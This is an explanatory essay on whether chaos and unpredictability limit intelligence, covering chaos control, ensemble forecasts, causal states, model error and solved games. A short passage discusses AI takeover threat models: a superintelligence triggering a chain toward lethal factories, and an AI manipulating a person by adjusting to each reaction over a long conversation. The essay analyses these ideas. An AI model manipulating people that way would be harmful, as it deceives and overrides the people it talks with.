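Whether chaos in neurons affects a person's decisions is unclear. Recordings from the whole brain are unpredictable, but researchers can seldom tell whether chaos or noise is responsible. People also predict one another fairly well, for example when they arrange to meet for dinner. AI Impacts suggests that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at such times, or that their statistics may be stable. People may also predict their friends by imagining themselves in their position, which works because their brains are similar. So the limit on prediction, if there is one, probably applies to the details of behaviour and to close decisions.

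### The claim that nobody can model a brain

A much stronger conclusion comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of a book first published in 2022. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They argue that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible:

1. A machine with human-level intelligence would need a software emulation of the human brain and the processes that support it.
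2. The brain is a complex system, and so is the world in which it acts.
3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. So no computer will ever match human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. In a review of the first edition, Simon (2023) lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems, including chaos, shifting boundaries, a steady supply of energy and parts that change their function. An "adequate" model is accurate enough for its purpose, so it may be approximate. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which imitates only part of the weather.

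In their latest statement, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rely mainly on non-ergodicity, another of the seven features, and less on chaos. In an ergodic system, one path followed for long enough has the same averages as a large collection of paths. They use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how this can fail. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a stake of £1 is worth about £131 on average, because a few players win enormous amounts, while the typical player has half a penny.

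A learning program relies on the future resembling its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if the world keeps producing new kinds of situations, good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

This is a real problem for machine learning, but it is separate from chaos. The doubling map is chaotic and also ergodic, since a typical path spends half its time in each half of the interval. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet an exact model of it fits on one line. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. More importantly, an agent may still succeed without a guarantee. Most drivers who move to a new country manage to drive well there, though they had no guarantee that they would.

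### Objections to the impossibility claim

The premise that nobody can build an adequate model needs the most support, because the conclusion is about what can never happen. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes having no known method for modelling complex systems from there being no possible method. Mathematicians have proved impossibility results of the second kind. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, which supports the stronger claim partly with the opinions of eminent physicists.

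He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model when an imperfect one might do. This objection is weaker, because their definition of "adequate" does not require perfection. But allowing imperfect models gives them more to prove, because they have to show that every possible approximation of the brain is too poor for the purpose.

*Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) disputes the premise that a machine would need to emulate the brain to have human-level intelligence. Nobody can build a simulation that predicts exactly where a particular hurricane will go, but a simulated hurricane can behave like a hurricane without following the path of any real one. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without making the same choices as any particular person. Simon compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce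 a human drummer's timing but still made music. Even if chaos in the brain soon made two copies of a person behave differently, both could be intelligent.

None of this shows that anyone can build such a machine. A more ambitious reply starts from a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably object that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment, but a living brain is intelligent without being able to do that.

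### People live in the same chaos

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) finds the book's conclusions stronger than its premises support. A commenter on the review objects that if coping with the world is mathematically impossible for a computer, it should also be impossible for people, who do cope.

Simon argues that whether people cope depends on what "coping" means. If it means doing as well as an agent with adequate models of the weather and the stock market, people do not cope, since they pack both an umbrella and suncream, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but computers can follow rules of thumb too.

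Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligence is the ability to respond well to new situations without any preparation, and that the brain has this ability. If a brain can respond well to something it could not have forecast, then responding well does not require a forecast. They therefore need another reason why a machine cannot do it, and the one they give is that a machine can only run models. But a thermostat runs a very simple model, with no information about the weather outside, and still keeps a room warm through a cold night that nobody predicted.

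The same objection is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who accept that their ceilings apply to people. But it counts against anyone who infers from those ceilings that machines cannot far surpass people. That inference holds only if people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and chaos theory gives no reason to believe they have.

In a related argument discussed by AI Impacts, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggest that intelligence matters less in jobs with long-term goals. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. From this they argue that people helped by specialised AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

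### Steering a system that nobody can forecast

The other major objection is that doing well does not require prediction. Many people can balance a broom on one hand for a minute, though they cannot predict which way it will be leaning at the end. If the broom is a metre long, a small lean grows nearly 50-fold every second, so a one-minute forecast would need a starting angle accurate to about 100 decimal places. People keep the broom upright by seeing each lean while it is small and moving their hand to cancel it.

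Skilled pinball players do something similar. The 12-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches. A player who catches the ball on a flipper removes the accumulated error and can then aim for a ramp that avoids the chaotic part of the table.

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method for steering chaotic systems with small corrections. One example of a chaotic system is the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), a simple model of an animal population in which x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one and r is the growth rate. At r = 4 the map is chaotic, and small errors double each year on average. If x is exactly 0.75 it stays there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, but the slightest error drives it away. The method uses small corrections to keep the population near 0.75.

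1. Watch the system and find a state that would repeat itself if nothing disturbed it. Here that is 0.75. (A cycle of several states also works, and chaotic systems usually contain infinitely many.)
2. Measure how errors grow near that state, and how much a small change in some adjustable setting alters the next state. Here an error of e becomes about −2e after one year, and raising r by 0.1 raises the next x by about 0.019.
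3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the chosen state. A chaotic system sooner or later will. It takes somewhat over 100 years on average to come within 0.01.
4. Change the setting just enough to cancel the error that would otherwise appear next year. Here that means adding 10.67e to r.
5. Measure again and repeat.

The table starts both populations at 0.76.

| Year | x if left alone | x with corrections | r used for the next corrected step |
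|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7600 | 0.7600 | 4.1067 |
| 1 | 0.7296 | 0.7491 | 3.9899 |
| 2 | 0.7891 | 0.7500 | 3.9999 |
| 3 | 0.6656 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 4 | 0.8903 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |
| 5 | 0.3907 | 0.7500 | 4.0000 |

The largest correction changes r by less than 3%. Chaos helps because it amplifies small corrections as well as small errors. With several variables, the correction only has to put the system on a path along which the remaining distance to the chosen state shrinks by itself. William Ditto and colleagues demonstrated the method in 1990 on a flexible metal ribbon in a changing magnetic field.

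Without corrections, the population would stay within 0.01 of its target for 100 years only if its starting value were set to within about 10⁻³². A controller that measures the population each year to within 0.001 and corrects it can keep it within about 0.002 of the target for as long as the controller operates. The controller does this with a very rough model, a straight-line approximation that is good only near 0.75.

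Steering still requires information. By the data-rate theorem in control theory, a controller must receive more than one bit per step on average if errors double at every step. One bit per step is also the rate at which the logistic map at r = 4 produces new information. A controller can collect those hundred or so bits as it goes, while a forecaster would need them all at the start, in a single extremely precise measurement.

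Simon's example of successful modelling fits this account. He cites NASA's recent asteroid missions, including one that brought home a sample and another that struck its target, as evidence that good enough approximations exist for those who look for them. But both spacecraft corrected their course on the way, so the missions are at least as much an example of steering.

### How much is a long-range forecast worth?

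*Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), by the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, models a decision-maker who adjusts to a changing environment and pays for each adjustment. In this model, short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even if adjustments are costly and the distant future is important and very uncertain.

For example, suppose a café sets its staffing level each week. Being x away from the level needed costs x², changing the level by x costs 2x², and the owner cares about future weeks as much as this one. The best level for this week is then a weighted average of last week's level (weight 1/2), the level needed this week (1/4), the forecast for next week (1/8), the forecast for the week after (1/16), and so on. A forecast for ten weeks ahead has a weight of 1/4,096, so even a large error in it barely changes what the owner should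 do now. By the time that week arrives, the owner will have much better information.

Flexibility matters less as changes become more expensive. If changing the level costs 90x² instead, the forecast for ten weeks ahead counts about 35% as much as this week's need. A dam is an extreme case because nobody can move it after it is built, so its designers have to consider floods many decades away. But even they only need to know how often large floods occur, not the dates.

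### Plans that nobody can correct

Steering works only while the agent has access to the system. If the controller in the example stops after two years, the population is within a hundred-thousandth of its target at that point, but the error then doubles each year as before and passes 0.1 about 14 years later. Delays also do harm, because if a measurement arrives four years late, each error grows 16-fold before the controller corrects it.

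This matters for stories in which a superintelligence sets off a long chain of events with one small act. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice with the next person, and this eventually leads to factories that can kill everyone. It calls such plans ridiculous because the chain will pass through something chaotic at some point. *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning*, a post addressed to AI safety theorists, makes the same point about the atmosphere. Nobody can nudge a butterfly to cause a chosen historical event, because small pushes add up to a planned result only under active control.

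This counter-reply is correct, but it applies to fewer plans than it might seem. A plan can lead to the same result even when the details vary, just as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. A plan can also include something that makes corrections after its author has left. For example, a manager who sends a competent employee abroad does not have to foresee every delayed train, because the employee can adjust to delays along the way.

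Access also matters for manipulation. Heninger and Johnson argue that if people are partly unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over them. That is plausible for a single message with no follow-up. But in a long conversation, a manipulator can watch each reaction and adjust, as a good salesperson does, so it needs to predict only a sentence or two ahead.

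Weather is harder to control. AI Impacts notes that people can influence it a little by seeding clouds, and that controlling it would require new adjustments every day as the uncertainty grew. The steering method applies in principle, but the controller would need detailed measurements over a huge area and enough power to act on them quickly, and cloud seeding provides neither.

### Which tasks chaos limits

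Chaos sets a firm limit on what an agent can achieve when a task depends on the details of a chaotic system, the relevant moment lies beyond the prediction horizon, and nobody can intervene before then. If any of these conditions is missing, the limit is weaker or absent.

| Task | Does chaos limit it? |
|---|---|
| Say whether it will rain on one street at 3 p.m. in a month's time | Yes, for every agent |
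| Cause a chosen storm next year with a single push today | Yes, for every agent |
| Predict how one person will decide between two almost equal options | Perhaps, if chaos in neurons affects the decision |
| Choose the height of a dam | Only slightly, if the frequency of floods is predictable |
| Persuade someone over a long conversation | Much less than with a single message |
| Balance a broom or keep a spacecraft on course | No, if measurements and corrections are fast enough |
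| Play chess | No, since the players know the position exactly |

Chess has no measurement errors for chaos to amplify, but it is still very hard because there are far too many possible games for any computer to search.

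## Does unpredictability force an approximate model, or only a probabilistic one?

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and no flip affects any other. Nobody can predict the next flip with certainty, and even the best guess, which is always heads, is wrong 30% of the time. But a model that gives heads a probability of 70% is exact, because that is the true probability whatever the earlier flips were.

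Anyone who knows the probability can also store the flips without loss in less than one bit each, on average. The entropy is 0.7 log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 log₂(1/0.3), or about 0.88 bits per flip. A simple code that encodes the flips in pairs comes close to this limit.

| Pair | Probability | Code word |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.49 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 0.21 | 10 |
| Tails, heads | 0.21 | 110 |
| Tails, tails | 0.09 | 111 |

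This code averages 1.81 bits per pair, or 0.905 bits per flip, and arithmetic coding on a long record gets very close to 0.88. Someone who wrongly believed the coin was fair would need 1 bit per flip.

So unpredictability does not by itself force an approximate model, but it does make an exact one harder to learn. Someone who estimates the coin's bias from 1,000 flips will typically be wrong by about 1.4 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many flips. No finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly, whereas a child can learn the rules of noughts and crosses perfectly from a few games. The error hardly matters here, since it adds less than a thousandth of a bit per flip to the record. But an agent that has to learn its probabilities from a random world will nearly always get them slightly wrong.

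### Probabilities in a deterministic world

Unlike the coin, a chaotic system is deterministic. Laplace's intelligence would give every outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Any other probability reflects the forecaster's ignorance, so calling it exact may seem wrong.

A probabilistic model can still be exact given a particular measurement. In the doubling map, a forecaster who has measured 20 binary digits can only guess after 20 steps. If every continuation of those digits is equally likely, the best forecast anyone could make from that measurement gives each half of the interval a probability of one half from then on.

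The weak point is the assumption about the unmeasured digits. Another forecaster, who has measured nothing, might think larger starting numbers are more likely, in proportion to their size. That forecaster initially gives the right half of the interval a probability of 75%, compared with 50% for someone who thinks all numbers are equally likely. The 75% falls to 62.5% after one doubling and to 50.02% after ten, so the two forecasts become almost identical. Chaos destroys information about the starting state, including wrong beliefs, as long as those beliefs spread probability smoothly over the possible states.

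### Ensemble forecasting

Weather forecasters get their probabilities from ensemble forecasting, which means running a simulation many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements. If it rains in 35 of 50 runs, they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose a biologist uses the logistic map, the simple model of an animal population, with r = 4, and has measured the population as 0.3 of its maximum, to within 0.001. She simulates an ensemble of a thousand starting values in that range. The simulated populations stay close together for several years and then spread out, until after about ten years they cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

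After that, each population keeps changing, but the proportion of populations in each part of the range settles down. The probability that a population is below a share a of its maximum approaches (2/π) arcsin √a. In the long run, a population spends about 20% of years in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20% in the highest tenth, but only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55 of its maximum. Almost every starting value leads to this long-run distribution.

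The biologist can therefore give practically exact probabilities for the population in a hundred years, far beyond the prediction horizon, without measuring anything. This forecast is less informative than one for next year but no less accurate, and it is much easier to store because one line covers every starting state. This doesn't work as well for every system. The climate is changing, for example, so the long-run statistics of past weather are only a rough guide to future weather.

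The true distribution is harder to represent before the ensemble has spread out, because it can have a complicated shape and a limited number of runs gives only a sample of it. With 50 runs, the estimate of a true probability of 30% is typically off by six or seven points. Halving this error takes 200 runs. The estimate is a real approximation, but it results from limited computing power, since a forecaster with an unlimited computer could run as many starting states as necessary.

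### How good are the probabilities in practice?

Learned weather models can now produce ensembles too. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) calls an ensemble calibrated when its members are statistically indistinguishable from the truth.

 

The spread of the forecasts should therefore, on average, equal the error of their mean, giving a spread-to-error ratio of 1. A lower ratio means that the ensemble is overconfident. For the model in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, the ratio was within 4% of 1 from the third day on.

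*Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes another learned model, whose ratio averaged 0.99 over forecasts of one to ten days in both 2020 and 2022. Its mean forecast of upper-air conditions was also more accurate at every range than those of several earlier learned ensembles, including Google DeepMind's GenCast.

Probabilistic forecasts aren't automatically well calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests a system that forecasts directly from observations. Its ensemble was far too narrow at the start, with ratios between 0.43 and 0.68, but close to calibrated a day later.

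Even perfect calibration would not make the probabilities exact. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning, whatever the sky looked like, and be perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also use scores that improve when a forecast puts more probability near what actually happens. On one such score, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that a version of the learned model FGN, matched to GenCast in size, did at least as well as GenCast on 99.8% of the targets and 4% better on average. If so, GenCast's probabilities were not the best available.

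### How much of the past does a predictor need?

An agent often has only a record of past events to predict from, and its memory may be too small to hold it all. In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young worked out how much of the record an agent can forget without predicting worse. They grouped together pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and called each group a causal state. An agent that knows only the current causal state can predict as well as one that remembers the entire past, and no coarser grouping allows this.

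Every past gives the bent coin the same 70% chance of heads, so it has a single causal state and predicting it takes no memory. A bus timetable that repeats every week has seven causal states, one for each day, so an agent needs about 2.8 bits of memory to keep track of the day, even though the timetable is completely predictable.

A slightly more complex example is a night guard who works two-night shifts. Whenever he is not in the middle of a shift, he tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the night off or start a new shift. His manager sees only a log of which nights he worked.

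There are two causal states. If the guard is between shifts, he works tonight with probability one half. If he is in the middle of a shift, he is certain to work. The manager can tell which state he is in from the number of nights he has worked since his last night off, which is even if he is between shifts and odd if he is in the middle of one. She only has to remember whether that number is even or odd, which takes a single bit.

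Remembering the last few nights instead works less well. The table compares the methods by the average number of bits needed to record each new night, using the best probabilities each method allows.

| What the manager remembers | Bits per night |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.918 |
| Last night | 0.874 |
| The last two nights | 0.792 |
| The last ten nights | 0.675 |
| Whether the count is odd or even | 0.667 |

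Even remembering ten nights is not quite enough, because if the guard worked all ten, the manager can't tell when the guard's current shift began. The odd-or-even bit always gives exact probabilities.

The best possible lossless compression reduces a year of the guard's log to about 243 bits. The manager can throw away all but one of them and still predict the future as well as anyone could. Her model is exact even though her memory is a very lossy record of the past.

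### Simple processes that need endless memory

Some processes have infinitely many causal states, even though their rules are just as short. Suppose a machine part is either sound or cracked. Each day, a sound part develops a hidden crack with probability one half. From the next day on, a cracked part breaks with probability one half each day. When it breaks, an engineer replaces it with a sound one that evening. The log records only whether the part broke each day.

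After one day without a breakage, the chance that a new part is cracked is 1/2. After two days it is 2/3, after three days 3/4, and after n days n/(n + 1). The chance that it breaks on the following day is half of this, so it rises from 1/4 to 1/3 to 3/8 and approaches 1/2 without reaching it. Every value of n gives a different probability, so each is a separate causal state.

The machine's condition, sound or cracked, takes only one bit to store. But an observer who cannot see the crack has to count the days, and no finite memory can hold every possible count, so a finite agent must approximate.

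However, the necessary approximation is tiny. A four-bit counter can distinguish the counts from 0 to 14 and treat all higher counts alike. Those higher counts occur on only about one day in 3,900, and the predicted probability is then wrong by at most about three percentage points. Each breakage resets the count, so the error does not build up.

Other processes take infinite memory to predict exactly, even on average. Alexandra Jurgens and Crutchfield showed in 2021 that this is common even among processes with only a few hidden states, because they can have uncountably many causal states. But an agent can usually come very close to exact prediction with a modest amount of memory. These cases support the view that bounded agents have to approximate, though they don't show that the errors matter much.

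### What happens if the equations are slightly wrong?

The machine's observer and the guard's manager both know the correct rules. Real forecasters seldom do, and this leads to the most serious objection to the idea that probabilities can take care of chaos. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a slight error in a nonlinear model's equations can make its probabilities misleading. (In a nonlinear model, effects are not simply proportional to their causes.)

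"Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices" describes two apprentices to Laplace's intelligence, which it calls the Demon. Both can calculate without limit, but neither can measure the present exactly. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations, so she can run an ensemble of possible starting states through them and get probabilities as good as her measurements allow. The Freshman Apprentice has equations that are slightly wrong.

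Their example is a pond of fish, where x is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman uses the logistic map and predicts that next week's value will be 4x(1 − x). Frigg and colleagues write the true law as a longer formula, but it amounts to multiplying the Freshman's prediction by

1 − 0.02(1 − 2x)².

The Freshman's prediction for the following week is thus never more than about 2% too high, and its absolute error never exceeds 0.005. The two laws are hard to tell apart on a graph.

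Frigg and colleagues gave both apprentices the same 1,024 starting values, clustered around the true one, and divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins. The two ensembles still overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they were almost completely separate, so the Freshman was giving high probabilities to outcomes that would not happen and almost none to those that would.

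They repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points. After eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half of the pairs were about as badly mismatched as in the first example. Better measurements would not have helped the Freshman, because his equations soon gave wrong results even from the exact starting value.

The horizon formula explains the timing. Errors in this map double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 grows to the size of the whole range in slightly under eight weeks. It makes little difference whether the error was in the measurement or the equation.

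After 16 and 32 weeks, the two ensembles looked similar again because both had spread out into nearly the same long-run distribution. The Freshman's forecasts are therefore good at first, badly misleading for a while, and then roughly right but uninformative. Frigg and colleagues warn that this recovery is specific to this pair of equations. Two similar equations can have quite different long-run distributions, and a changing system such as the climate may not have a fixed one.

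### The Pond Casino

Small errors in probabilities can also be expensive. In a second experiment, the Freshman opens a casino and takes bets on which bin the fish population will be in four weeks ahead, a range at which his forecasts still look good. He sets the payouts from his probabilities, so a £1 bet on an outcome he gives a 5% chance pays £20.

Nine gamblers who knew nothing about fish each started with £1,000. One bet a tenth of her money each round on outcomes to which the Freshman gave a probability above one half, another on those between a quarter and a half, and so on down to the least likely. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had increased their money at least tenfold and two were bankrupt. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, giving the casino £1 million each time, most casinos failed within a few rounds and none lasted beyond 40.

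The heaviest losses came from likely outcomes that the Freshman considered very unlikely. Frigg and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the payouts. If the Freshman treats every outcome as having at least a 5% chance, only two gamblers still win, and with a minimum of 20% none do. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 100%. With the 20% minimum, an event with a 95% chance keeps its 95%, but its failure to happen counts as 20%. The extra 15% is a safety margin for errors in the model.

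This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace uncertain forecasts with exact probabilities. But it arises from an error in the equations, so it doesn't show that an unpredictable world forces an agent that knows the rules to approximate. The Senior Apprentice, who knows the equations, doesn't have this problem despite facing the same chaotic pond.

### How common is the problem?

In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, Thompson and Smith describe the general danger as having equations that are arbitrarily close to the correct ones but solutions that are not. The name is a play on the butterfly effect, but here the error is in the model instead of the starting state.

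Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) reply in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* that most of these claims are overstated and that the analogy between the pond and climate science is weak. One of their reasons, summarised in *An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017), is that climate projections estimate how long-run averages will change under different conditions, such as different levels of greenhouse gases, rather than trying to follow the weather from a particular starting state. The Freshman's worst errors came in the middle period, when the starting state still mattered.

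This reply helps only if the averages are insensitive to errors in the equations, and sometimes they aren't. Nabergall and colleagues acknowledge that some climate models predict the collapse of a major Atlantic current as the world warms, while others with similar descriptions of ocean mixing do not.

Frigg and colleagues mainly argue that the pond is typical, and they support this claim with a mathematical property called structural stability. Roughly, a system has this property if every sufficiently similar law produces the same overall pattern of paths, apart from some stretching and bending. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems lack it and cannot even be approximated by systems that have it. Frigg and colleagues infer that small errors in nonlinear models should be presumed dangerous, though they admit they have no rigorous proof that Smale's result leads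 to bad probabilities.

Nabergall and colleagues answer that a system lacks structural stability if even one very similar law produces a different pattern. This criterion doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are, how quickly they grow or how many similar laws cause them. The solar system is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict its movements extremely well. The standard definition also requires each state to have only one possible predecessor, so it doesn't apply to the logistic map. In the pond, both 0.3 and 0.7 lead to 0.84.

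These objections seem right, and they remove most of the support for a general presumption against nonlinear models. The objections to the pond example itself are more mixed. Nabergall and colleagues prove that any change to a law, however strange, can be scaled down until its effect after one step is as small as desired. Some of these changes will do great harm later and others almost none, so a single example cannot show how common the harmful ones are. They also argue that the change in the pond example is large, because the two formulas differ enormously for some values of x between −2 and 3. But x measures how full the pond is, so it must lie between 0 and 1. Within that range, the change is an overestimate of at most 2%, which seems like an ordinary modelling mistake.

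The pond is also unusual because the starting values were packed into a range narrower than the error in the equation, or not much wider. The two ensembles could not have separated so completely otherwise. If the apprentices had known the fish population only to within 0.02, both ensembles would have spread over most of the possible values before the wrong equation could pull them apart. Probabilities from a slightly wrong model are therefore most dangerous when the measurements are much more accurate than the model.

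Weather forecasting sometimes meets this condition. Nabergall and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, the European ensemble correctly predicted that the storm would hit the New York area, while the American ensemble predicted that it would go out to sea. The difference between the models mattered more than the uncertainty about the starting state.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, points out that both sides accept that errors in a model's equations can sometimes be a serious problem. They disagree about how often this happens, and about whether structural stability helps to identify those cases. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and maintain that such errors limit probability forecasts in principle when a model is structurally unstable. Nobody has a rigorous way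 to tell in advance how badly these errors affect a given climate model.

### When are probabilities enough?

Unpredictability forces an agent to use only a probabilistic model, not an approximate one, if the agent knows the rules, knows how likely each possibility is for the details it hasn't measured, and has enough memory and computing time to use this knowledge. The manager of the night guard meets these conditions. So does the Senior Apprentice, but only because Frigg and colleagues gave her unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power may have to treat some events as random even though they follow a rule. The amount that looks random to such an agent is called time-bounded entropy.

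When one of the conditions fails, the probabilities themselves become approximate. Chaos doesn't put errors into the equation, but it can make their effect on the forecast much larger. If the fish population grew at a rate of 2 instead of 4, it would settle at half of the pond's capacity, and a weekly error of 0.005 in the equation would shift the forecast by only about 0.005, no matter how many weeks ahead it was. In the chaotic pond, the same error ruins the forecast within eight weeks.

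An agent that suspects its equations are inaccurate can add small random changes to each step of its simulations. The ensemble of simulations then spreads out faster and is less likely to miss what happens. Lam describes a similar use of random disturbances in climate modelling. A more ambitious method is to average over many models, weighted by how plausible each one is. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can list all the possible models or say how to weight them, and that the average would still differ from the true probabilities. They are right, but an approximate average can still be much safer than a single overconfident model.

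Agents can also check their probabilities against what happens. Weather forecasters do this every day, and for 20 years an international archive, described in ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026), has let researchers compare the ensembles of different weather centres. A forecaster whose 70% chances come true only half the time will find out within months. Frigg and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a British project gave probabilities for the temperature on the hottest day of 2080 in central London, and nobody can check those in time to correct them.

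## Can a fully predictable world still force approximation?

Chess involves no chance or measurement error, and a phone can compute exactly how the board will look after any legal move. An agent with unlimited memory and time could work out from the rules alone whether White can force a win from the starting position, but nobody knows the answer. So although chess is fully predictable, every real player has to estimate who is winning.

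A chess player knows exactly what position each move will produce but has to estimate the move's distant consequences. An agent can therefore have an exact model of every step and still be wrong about where the steps lead. If limited time forces such errors even in chess, then unpredictability is not the only thing that forces approximation.

### Solved games

Checkers, or draughts on an eight-by-eight board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer (2007) announced a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989.

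Much of the work went into tables for the end of the game, which programmers build backwards:

1. List every position with only a few pieces left, and mark those in which the player to move has already lost.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

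According to Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*, there are 39 trillion endgame positions with ten pieces, and Schaeffer's program can calculate them all. A search forward from the opening then only had to reach one of those positions. It could also skip most positions along the way, because proving that a player can avoid losing takes only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million possible positions in checkers.

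Chess has similar tables for every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. Some wins in them take more than 500 moves of perfect play, far more than any program could find by looking ahead. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* puts the complete seven-piece set at over 18 terabytes and reports that each extra piece has multiplied the storage more than a hundredfold. Lichess' *Op1* describes 63 tebibytes of tables that cover only some of the eight-piece positions. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a May 2026 thread on a programmers' forum, Koistinen estimated that computing just White's wins with eight pieces would take about three years on 150 large hard drives. Another developer replied that the estimate's assumed average of five hours per table was much too optimistic, but that it also seemed to count too many tables.

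Full chess, which starts with 32 pieces, has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer that examined 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to get through them all. A proof could again skip most positions, but nobody knows how many. *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (Dornbusch, 2026) reports Musk's forecast that chess will be "entirely solved".

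Chess programs therefore look some way ahead and then estimate the value of the positions they reach. They cannot stay exact by using only proven results, because they have to move within a time limit.

### Long fast models and short slow ones

A program that plays perfect chess is easy to write. It tries every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, but the stars would burn out before it finished. Finzi and colleagues compare this short program with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's neural network contains tens of millions of adjustable numbers. The approximate model is much longer than the exact one. Its extra length stores general lessons about which positions tend to win, which replace calculations that would take too long.

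In the discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, a post about agents that are part of their own environment, two commenters disagree about whether such a player "approximates" perfect play. One argues that a strong chess player does not follow an ideal procedure even roughly, because the player may choose moves that resemble the ideal ones but finds them in a completely different way. The other answers that searching a limited number of moves ahead and then scoring the result is a cut-down version of the perfect search, and works well. The two are talking about different things. A model is approximate because its predictions contain errors, and those predictions can be close to the truth whatever method produces them.

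A player can sometimes avoid estimating even when the number of possible games is huge. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With a million stones, the number of possible games has more than 260,000 digits. But a player who always leaves a multiple of four will win, because whatever the opponent takes, the player can bring the total for that round to four. Anyone who knows this can tell in a second which player can force a win from any pile.

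Chess has no comparable shortcut, at least on large boards. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that when chess is extended to boards of any size, the time needed to find perfect moves grows exponentially with board size. Unlike many results about hard problems, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. An agent whose computing time grows more slowly than that must misjudge some positions or leave them undecided, even if it knows the rules perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover the ordinary board, where a shortcut might still exist.

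### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after many steps with much less work than running every step. He based the idea on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change by fixed rules. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either 1 or 0, and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule sets the next value for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The table gives three of them.

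| Left, centre, right | Rule 15 | Rule 30 | Rule 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(A rule's number is its column of answers, read downwards as a binary number.)

Rule 15 is easy to predict. Each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so at every step the whole row moves one place to the right and all its values flip. After a million steps, the row has moved a million places, and the flips have cancelled out because there were an even number of them. To find any cell's value, an observer only has to look up the starting value a million places to its left.

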